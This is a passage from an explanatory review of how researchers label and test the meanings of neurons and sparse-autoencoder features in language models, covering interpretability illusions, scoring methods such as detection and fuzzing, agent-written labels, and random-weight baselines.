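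They checked this by comparing the distances among the ten sentences in each top-ten list with the distances from each sentence to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole collection. If the two sets of distances are similar, the list is probably a single neighbourhood. The overlap between the two sets averaged 0.026 for lists in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Lists with a pattern had the higher overlap in all four collections, though in the two from Wikipedia the difference was too weak to be convincing by itself.

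The annotators were the third source. In 15 of the 29 random selections, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern. Based on the same figures, a single annotator would have reported one about a third of the time. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction examined, and another recorded 1.6.

The annotators saw a real pattern, because BERT does group similar sentences together. Their mistake would have been to attribute the theme of a group of nearby sentences to the neuron that happened to point towards it.

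The study also found some meanings that held up across all four collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences in a collection by activation and divided them into five equal groups. They then tested whether each of 915 words common in all four collections became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs passed this test in any one collection, and 1.9% passed in all four. A random ordering would pass in one collection 1.7% of the time and, if the collections were independent, in all four less than once in ten million tries.

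Some neurons do track particular words across very different kinds of text. The words tracked by the most neurons were mostly ones like "can", "is", "that" and "if". The frequency of "can", for example, changed steadily with activation in 120 of the 768 neurons. Reading ten questions about songs would not have revealed this pattern, which was found by counting words over the full range of activations.

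### What the strongest activations leave out

The examples that activate a feature most strongly are also an unrepresentative sample of its behaviour. In the Quora data, the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. Such a question may rank highly because it is extreme in many respects, and it tells a reader little about any one neuron. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of questions, so unusual questions don't fully explain it.

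Features that mix several concepts are hard to recognize from a short list of examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten concepts, and a collection in which every sentence expresses exactly one. The ten sentences that activate the direction most might then include one for each concept. A reader would see no pattern and might call the direction meaningless.

The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make. Suppose a feature responds strongly to Korean text and more weakly to HTTP requests. If the collection contains enough Korean, the top 20 examples will all be Korean, even if HTTP requests outnumber Korean passages a hundred to one. The reader will then record only one meaning for the feature.

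As an invented but plausible example, suppose a feature is active on 100,000 tokens in a large body of text. The 20 strongest activations are then 0.02% of the total. If each of those has a strength of 10 and the others average 1, the top 20 contribute 200 to a sum of more than 100,000. The strongest activations may well affect the model most at the tokens where they occur, which is a decent reason to look at them. But a label such as "Korean text" describes when the feature responds in general, and nearly all of its responses are outside the top 20.

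A list of activating passages also doesn't show where the feature is inactive. If the twenty strongest examples are all Korean recipes, the feature could be active on all Korean text or only on Korean recipes. To tell which, the reader needs Korean passages on which the feature is inactive, and the ranking leaves those out.

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on several datasets. A reader can also include examples from the middle and bottom of the activation range, along with passages where the feature is inactive. Each step makes the list messier and the label harder to write, which is probably a good sign.

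### How the illusion has aged

The BERT result is several years old, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single vector for each sentence. Much of the labelling since then has been of SAE features, token by token. SAE features should have fewer meanings than neurons, so it would be wrong to assume that they also have 2.5 patterns each. Bolukbasi and colleagues called for replications on individual tokens, other models and images.

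The causes of the illusion are less dated than the number. People still choose the text, ranking by activation still selects extreme examples, and a person or language model asked to find a pattern still tends to supply one. A label like "song titles" may be more likely to be right for an SAE feature, but the list of top examples looks much the same when the label is wrong.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, later used "interpretability illusion" for a different problem, which arises in experiments that copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to the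 way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

That dispute is about interventions, so it doesn't affect the 2021 finding about reading features from examples. A researcher could avoid Makelov's illusion and still mislabel a neuron because all the examples came from Quora.

### Proposals from interpretive scholars

Scholars in anthropology and the humanities have much more practice at interpreting texts than engineers do, and some have proposed ways to apply that skill to language models. For this section, it matters whether their proposals concern the features inside a model or the text it produces.

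Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, come closest to the first. They propose a joint field between linguistic anthropology, which studies how people use language in social life, and machine-learning interpretability. They analyse a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and ask how the two produce meaning together. They also suggest that researchers should examine how models internally represent the relationships between language and culture. But the conversation they analyse is evidence about a model's outputs and a user's responses, so it can't support a label for any particular feature.

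In the position paper *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) borrow thick description from Geertz and propose that language models could help produce it on a large scale. A hospital, for example, might keep verbal accounts of what health means in a patient's life alongside figures such as length of stay. Their proposal uses models to describe people, and they state that they are not concerned with making meaning legible inside the models themselves.

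A larger group, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, start from hermeneutics, the branch of the humanities concerned with how to interpret something and how to judge whether an interpretation is legitimate. One of its central ideas is the hermeneutic circle. A reader uses a line of a poem to revise their view of the whole poem, then uses the new view to reread the line, and so on. The group identifies three problems that generative AI shares with this kind of reading:

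- Situatedness means that a thing has meaning only in a context. A reader today and a reader in nineteenth-century America will not find the same things in *Huckleberry Finn*.
- Plurality means that several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities have different frameworks for making sense of the world. One group may see bias where another sees its own values.
- Ambiguity means that interpretations naturally conflict, and that resolving the conflict is not always desirable. A poem with only one possible reading would be a poorer poem.

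Their practical advice concerns models' outputs and how people use them. They want benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, to run over several exchanges, include the people using the system, and take account of the cultural setting as well as the model's answer.

They also discuss what happens inside a model. They call generative systems "context machines" because such systems represent a word by the contexts in which it tends to occur. They suggest reading self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the passage, as a form of the hermeneutic circle. This analogy is with the general design of these models, and it would be just as good whatever an individual feature turned out to mean. The paper does not examine any neuron or SAE feature.

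In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, Alkhamissi, Xiao and colleagues also focus on how people evaluate models. They examined 20 benchmarks of cultural knowledge and behaviour and identified six recurring faults, including treating countries as cultures and overlooking differences within a culture.

These proposals therefore offer no tested procedure for labelling features, but some of their ideas are useful to people who read top-activating examples. Neuron 221 illustrates situatedness, since its apparent meaning depended on which dataset the reader was looking at. A label would be less misleading if it included the name of the dataset the examples came from.

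The idea that conflicting interpretations can all be valid applies less well to features than to art. Two critics can disagree about whether Andy Warhol's soup cans celebrate consumerism or attack it, and both readings may be defensible. If two researchers disagree about whether a feature means "personal experiences" or "warm language", they can test the labels on text that neither has read yet. For example, an angry account of a miserable childhood is personal without being warm, so they can give it to the model and see whether the feature is active.

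## Testing whether a label predicts activation

To test a label, researchers give it and some new text to a reader, usually a language model, that can't see the activations. The reader then predicts where in the text the feature will be active.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, the first widely used test of this kind, in 2023. They gave GPT-4 a neuron's label and a passage, and asked it to predict how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

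Suppose a feature's activation is 8 at "coffee" in "She ordered a coffee and a bun", and 0 at the other six words. A reader who predicts 10 at "coffee" and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. A reader who predicts 5 at both "coffee" and "bun", and 0 elsewhere, gets 0.65.

Simulation takes a lot of work because the reader has to produce a number for every token, so researchers tend to use only a few passages per feature, some that activate it very strongly and some picked at random. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this over-represents the strongest activations. They also doubt that exact strengths matter much. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active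 at all. They think a good label should let a reader separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

Two of their tests are now common:

- In detection, the reader sees the label and some whole passages, and says which of them activate the feature anywhere.
- In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the reader says whether these are the tokens on which the feature is active.

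Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can show what is wrong with it. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" only in recipes, but its label is "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing because the correctly marked tokens are all "the". It scores badly on detection because nearly every English passage contains "the", and most are not recipes.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests that don't ask the reader a direct question. One measures whether knowing the label helps a language model predict an activating passage. The other, embedding scoring, treats the label as a search query and checks whether activating passages match it better than other passages do. They also proposed a causal test, a score for a feature's effects on output.

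Like reading examples, these tests depend on the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, about 15% never activated in that sample, so it could not be used to test their labels. Only 1% never activated in a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

The choice of examples also affects the label. A model shown only the strongest examples tends to write a short, specific label that fails on weaker activations, while showing it examples from the full range of activations can make the label too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues used 40 examples of 32 tokens each, and they expected this to miss features that depend on longer text.

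### Precision, recall and accuracy

A score can look excellent even when the label is poor. Suppose a sample of text has 10,000 tokens and a feature is active on 100 of them. A reader who has the label "coffee" predicts that it will be active on 150 tokens, and is right about 60:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader predicts active | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Reader predicts inactive | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
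| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the reader's positive predictions that are correct, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the reader predicted, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here 9,870 out of 10,000, or 98.7%.

The accuracy is high because the feature is nearly always inactive. A reader who ignored the label and always predicted "inactive" would score 99.0%. Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy. Low precision suggests that the label is too broad, and low recall suggests that the label leaves out some of what activates the feature.

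Researchers often avoid the problem with accuracy by testing equal numbers of active and inactive examples, but this can hide low precision. Suppose the test uses all 100 active tokens and 100 random inactive ones, and the reader still predicts 60 of the active tokens correctly. In the full sample, the reader wrongly picked 90 of the 9,900 inactive tokens, or 0.9%, so the smaller test should contain about one such mistake. Precision for the same label and feature therefore rises from 40% (60 out of 150) to about 98% (60 out of 61).

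The 90 mistakes are probably in passages about tea, cafés and breakfast, which a random sample of inactive tokens would rarely include. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for "close negative sentences", which resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They report that such sentences are better at exposing false labels, and that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. They also divide a label into components, so it can describe a feature with several meanings, and refine it over several rounds.

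*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses counterexamples to challenge a more ambitious kind of label, "reasoning". Some are versions of a supposed reasoning feature's top-activating reasoning passages in which the feature's activation is suppressed. The paper concludes that, in the settings it examines, SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. A "reasoning" label might pass an ordinary detection test because these patterns and reasoning usually appear in the same passages.

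In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited natural-language explanations of neurons. According to Paulo and colleagues, the audit found that existing scores did not measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron.

### Coffee and coffins

Close negatives help when a label is too broad. The coffee study by Ronge and colleagues (January 2026) includes a label that is too narrow, because its feature is also active on something the label gives no reason to expect.

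Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model with 32 layers, and a published SAE for each layer with about 32,000 features. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the feature labels. They first looked for a feature as clear as Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and chose one in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

This feature's label predicted its activation well. In a paragraph about a café, the feature was active on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, though it missed specialist terms such as "portafilter" and "crema". It was also active on German and Japanese translations of the paragraph. The researchers then wrote sentences in four categories, ranging from quantum physics to cappuccino. Both the highest and the average activation rose from each category to the next.

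The steering results were also consistent with the label. When the unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is", it wrote about margaritas and mojitos. With the feature raised, it wrote about coffee. Another prompt described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unmodified model continued it with "100% Arabica coffee". With the feature lowered, it wrote "100% natural" and then described a health product.

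A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee". It is active on "coffee", but also on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", and the unmodified model wrote about a coffin. When they steered the feature strongly downward, the model avoided the word "coffin" and used words such as "casket". It could still write about a burial, which suggests that steering had suppressed a piece of spelling rather than a topic. Similarly, a feature whose label refers to Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected words containing "mor".

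The "references to coffee" label might still pass an ordinary predictive test. If coffee comes up 50 times as often as coffins in the test passages, a reader who predicts activation on every mention of coffee and nowhere else will have perfect precision and 98% recall. Using passages about tea as close negatives would not expose the mistake, because the feature is presumably inactive on them, as the label implies. To find the mistake, someone has to think of trying "coffin" or look through the feature's activations for passages that don't fit the label.

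A third feature has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but also on a photographer's exposure settings. Lowering its activation removed the advice to wear protective glasses from the model's writing about chemical experiments, and the word "exposure" from its writing about camera settings. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or steering failed. A misleading label is the most natural explanation, because the feature's activations and the effects of steering both extend to photography.

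Labels for sadness, hypothetical phrases like "would have" and lists did predict where their features were active, and steering those features produced sad, hypothetical and list-like text. But some labels could hardly describe when their features respond. For example, one feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 contains five features whose labels mention coffee, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "drinks, particularly wine and coffee". For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label better than the other four labels, then measured how active all five features were on them. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active on its own list, but only two were. The wine and coffee feature was not active on "coffee"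 alone, but was active after words like "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison.

The 32 dictionaries contain about a million features in total, but Ronge and colleagues discuss only a few dozen, so their study can't show how often labels are wrong. They say they lacked the resources to be representative and selected examples to caution against hasty generalization from successes. The study also covers only one model, one family of SAEs and one way of writing labels, and its steering results are mostly comparisons between individual continuations. It does show that a wrong label can look as plausible as a correct one, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on a particular feature for safety.

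### How often labels fail

In a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to count the failures. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for writing labels and scoring them by detection and fuzzing. They compared Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for the small language model Gemma 2 2B with labels written by people. A label had to account for most of the feature's activations, hold in edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect the feature had on the output, and fit into one or two short sentences.

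By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven described the feature's range of activation poorly, usually by being too broad or too narrow. Seven described the input when the feature was mainly about the next word the model would write. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long labels used 89 words for what the researchers described in six, "temporal information in formal event announcements".

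The 38% failure rate is not the share of false labels, because a long-winded label may be true, and one that omits the feature's effect on output may still predict its activation. With only fifty features, the true failure rate by the same criteria could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. Parkhamchuk and Payne made the judgements themselves, and other researchers might have been more lenient.

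The seven labels that missed an effect on the output show a limit of describing features by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words connected with reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, but the text before those places has no simple description. The label's detection score was only 0.6. A researcher would find the pattern much more easily by looking at what the feature makes the model write.

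### Agents that revise labels

Several teams have replaced labelling from a single reading of examples with labelling by an agent, a language model that can use tools and work in several steps. Much as a careful researcher would, the agent proposes a label, writes passages to test it, checks the feature's activations on them and revises the label. The label therefore depends on failed predictions as well as striking examples.

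In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes several competing labels for each feature and designs experiments to test them. The paper reports that the agent's final labels do better than those from existing methods, both at predicting activations and in a generative test. In generative tests, a language model usually uses the label to write passages that should activate the feature.

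*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which tests a feature's label by writing 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched ones that shouldn't. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, then revises it up to four times. Finally, it ranks the original label and its revisions together.

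A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and randomly ordered, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The agent also uses the same measures to choose its revisions and to judge the result, so we should expect some improvement on them even if the labels become no more accurate.

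Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's individual cases are more persuasive. One feature was originally labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature activated mainly on informal French, and all four revised labels mention French. For another feature, labels about computer code and about medical research did roughly equally well, so the agent reported both and marked the feature as polysemantic.

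An agent testing the label "coffee" can miss that the feature also activates on "coffin". If it tests the label with 12 passages about coffee and 12 about tea, the label will pass. The agent has to look for activations outside the label, which is harder than checking examples the label suggests.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent with tools for exactly this kind of search. It could sample weak activations, write pairs of passages that differed in one respect, try to break its own label, and steer the model. In one case it tried sentences about music videos and found that a feature was about recorded evidence, not the word "video". The researchers then compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels from human experts, on 27 features:

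| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent did no better than Delphi, and the experts did much worse than both. The experts could test prompts and steer the model, and they wrote their labels to satisfy the five criteria that many of Delphi's labels had failed.

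Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scores penalize careful labels. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label specified "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and "to" in "to date", and scored 59%. For another feature, the expert's label correctly said that the feature predicts a next word related to applications. It scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A detection score depends on how well a particular reader can use the label, so an accurate label with several qualifications can score lower than a rough one that is easy to apply.

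The embedding scores give some support to this view. Embedding scoring doesn't rely on a language model to reason from the label, and the experts were only 1.6 points behind on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels for Delphi and the agent and also carried out the evaluations, so it may have worked better with its own phrasing. But the human labels could also have been less accurate than their writers believed. The researchers judged those labels better by their own criteria and had no independent answer to check them against.

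Optimizing for the score also changed how the agent worked. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then spent 45 attempts rewording the label to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used steering, because knowing a feature's effects doesn't help a reader predict its activations. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

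Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores, since many have no clean one-sentence description, but they call their evidence for this weak. Their results make it harder to assume that more investigation will raise the score, though they are not directly comparable with those for SAGE, which used different models and measures. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, while Paulo and colleagues estimated $200 for a million labels with their simpler method.

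### One label for many features

A label can predict a feature's activations well without identifying the feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) studies this problem in 722 features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these features by hand for an earlier project on how features work together.

The 722 features had only 235 different labels. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". McCann also expresses the overlap in bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, the same as in a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85).

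McCann uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where one description fits many features. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one feature has many meanings. Each label may be true, but when someone says that a model uses its "plural nouns" feature for a task, a reader doesn't know which of the 101 features with that label they mean or whether another would do the same job.

Ordinary detection can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from others. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get identical scores. A label could score 95% for each of a hundred features without helping to tell them apart. Optimizing for detection may make this worse, since a general description that is true of many features can score well for each one.

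The 82% figure probably doesn't apply to dictionaries in general. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number, verb forms or gender, and repeated labels are likely in such a narrow range of subjects. Many of the features also come from different layers or even different models, where sharing a label may be harmless. McCann's counts also have a small discrepancy. The two models' totals of 470 and 277 add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate he mentions doesn't reduce this to 722. On the other hand, he counted only identical labels as collisions, so he treated "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different.

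The people who labelled the features often knew that a short label was not enough. They added notes to 70 features, and more than half of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Various features labelled "plural nouns" had notes about algebra, scientific writing or several languages. A database that keeps only the short label loses these distinctions.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with others that are active on similar text. For each pair of features, a reader uses the label to judge which of two passages is more likely to activate the labelled feature. One passage activates only that feature, and the other activates only its neighbour. A reader who guessed would be right half the time. McCann did not run this test. Ronge and colleagues' ten-term lists are a small, informal version of it, and the five coffee labels did badly on them.

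He also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which takes less work. This correction is too crude, because if 100 other features shared the label "plural nouns", a score of 95% would fall to less than 1%, even when those features were in different layers and the label was accurate for all of them.

### Scoring without a label

When a label scores badly, either the label is poor or the feature has no recognizable pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these possibilities by testing the feature without a label. In their intruder detection test, a reader sees five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The reader has to find the odd one out and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

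Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the four activating passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, its scores for each feature correlated with theirs at 0.83. Both human readers had designed the test, so it would help to know how other people would do.

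They also tried a faster method that uses a small model to measure how similar passages are. If a feature has a recognizable pattern, passages that activate it should be more similar to one another than to passages that don't. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing scores and 0.48 for detection scores. Detection's lower correlation is a reason not to treat a low detection score as proof that a feature is uninterpretable.

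A variation of the test checks whether the pattern a feature responds to changes with the strength of its activation. All five passages activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength from the other four. If the feature simply marked one concept as present or absent, the reader could only guess which passage was different, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B identified the passage 51% of the time when it was a weak example among four of the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when it was a strong example among four weak ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not simple on-off markers for a single meaning. They don't claim that the strength instead measures how much of a concept is present, because the results don't fit that explanation well either.

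Intruder detection can show whether a feature has a recognizable pattern before anyone names it. If readers can find the intruder but can't use the label to predict activations, the label needs more work. If they can't do either, a better description may not exist. This could help answer Parkhamchuk and Payne's question about whether the labels or the features are causing the low scores.

Readers can recognize a pattern in a feature's examples without knowing the right label for it. They could easily find an intruder placed among four sentences about coffee and still not know that the feature is also active on "coffin". The intruder test also doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the trained network. Measuring that requires a comparison with random baselines.

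### Labels written from internal vectors

All the methods so far start from passages. Another approach gives a language model the feature's direction and asks the model to describe it. In an early version from 2024, researchers inserted a feature into the model's internal state in place of a word and asked the same model what that word meant.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a model for this task. Their model receives the same short prompt for every feature, and partway through its layers they add the feature's direction to the vectors at certain tokens:

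h′ = h + αnv

Here h is the original vector at a token, v is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, and n is the average length of the original vectors at those tokens. The strength of the addition is set by α, usually 0.2. The later layers process the altered vectors, and the model writes a label without receiving any passage on which the feature is active.

Meng and colleagues trained the model on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. Those labels came from top-activating examples, and a language model had filtered out the less convincing ones. They then tested the model on features held out of training, using another language model to judge whether each new label agreed with the one in the database.

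In the best set-up, the labels agreed for 52% of 1,000 features that passed the same filter as the training data, 56% of 1,000 features that passed a stricter filter, and 81% of a special group of 200. Before training, agreement was below 3% on each set, so the model clearly learned to get some information from the directions. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, falling as low as 4%.

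Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. The system learned from labels based on examples and may repeat their mistakes. If the database labels a "coff" feature "references to coffee", a system that produces the same label scores well. A more accurate label can score lower because it differs from the database's. For one feature, the database label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the system produced "forever", the word that consistently activated the feature most.

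Adding the directions for "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes" produced the label "deadlines and exhaustion", and adding those for love and coffee produced "love of coffee". Reversing the direction of a "lessons learned" feature produced "lesson plan". These selected examples suggest that the labeling system responds to the content of a direction and hasn't just learned to write plausible labels, but they don't show that the labels describe when the features are active.

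Meng and colleagues didn't test whether a reader could use the new labels to predict activations. There is a particular reason to do so, because the system is given only a feature's decoder direction, while the SAE's encoder determines when the feature is active, and the two may suggest different descriptions. Detection and fuzzing would work on these labels as they do on any others, because neither test depends on where a label came from.

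## Comparing labels with random baselines and known answers

A label's score is hard to judge without knowing how labels score in a meaningless system. Suppose a researcher has a feature that is equally likely to come from a trained network or from a meaningless imitation of one. Its label scores above 0.85, as do 80% of the labels in the trained network. If only 10% of the labels in the imitation score that well, the odds are 8 to 1 that the feature came from the trained network. If 75% do, the odds are only 80 to 75, so the score barely helps identify the source.

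Some researchers build such imitations by randomizing the language model and training an ordinary SAE on it, which tests whether good scores depend on anything the language model learned. Others keep the trained language model and randomize part of the SAE, which tests whether good scores depend on what the SAE learned.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four altered versions:

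- In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise. The noise had the same mean and variance as the trained weights it replaced.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input and output.
- They also used the models as they were before any training.
- As a control, they kept all the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding. The word "coffee" therefore produced a different vector every time it occurred.

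Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE, and the labels were scored mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models, where the randomized versions scored relatively low.

The control did worse than the random networks, even though it had all the trained weights. So a good label score seems to depend mostly on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network preserves because it applies the same fixed calculation every time.

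The features support this explanation. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes, gym staff or medical equipment. Another was active on "papers". In the version with entirely random weights, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Its label began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". This label is wrong, although it sounds more like a concept than "the token 'Stark'" does.

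Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomized models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. When a feature in a randomized model did respond to many tokens, its label usually scored badly. Some features in the trained model responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. An average over 100 features hides these cases, which suggest learning.

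A random network may have readable features because its input already consists of a few active properties at a time, and random weights preserve this. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the active properties and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same properties are active but have new directions, which an SAE can look for instead. Random networks may also create some of this structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than they needed for the noise itself. The paper does not establish which effect matters more in language models.

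### Replies to the random-weights result

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the paper, one commenter argued that single-token features explain the similar scores. "Active on this token" is the easiest kind of label to write and test, so a network full of such features will score well. The commenter also pointed to a feature in a trained model that tracked a token's position in the text, and said that no SAE trained on a random network would contain it.

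The thread quotes a similar check that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They too found many single-token features, such as "span" and "file". The other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code. They could not find interpretations of these features that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

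This reply explains the result but doesn't remove the problem. If easy features raise the average, a high average is poor evidence that an SAE has found harder ones. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture learned information, and they limit their claim to the metrics. They originally called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the ICLR conference version has the narrower title.

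### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE. The researchers built three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder gives every feature a random direction that never changes. The encoder trains as usual.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, but each may move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
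- The Frozen Encoder has fixed random weights for deciding which inputs activate each feature. Training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, and report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. On label accuracy, the baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. On sparse probing, which here measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as a text's language, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

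These figures come from different baselines. The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the results for labels and causal editing, and the Frozen Decoder produced the one for probing. No baseline did as well as the trained SAE on everything:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
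| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The label result is also less surprising than it first appears, because a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's encoder was trained without restriction. The Frozen Encoder is the baseline that randomizes when features are active, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. It is still notable that so many random activation patterns had usable labels, but the Frozen Encoder did not match the trained SAE.

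Features in the Soft-Frozen Decoder can also move partway toward useful directions. Suppose a feature starts in a random direction r, and a useful direction t is perpendicular to it. The feature can move to 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with t. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a starting direction has practically no chance of being close enough to a given target to reach it exactly, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests.

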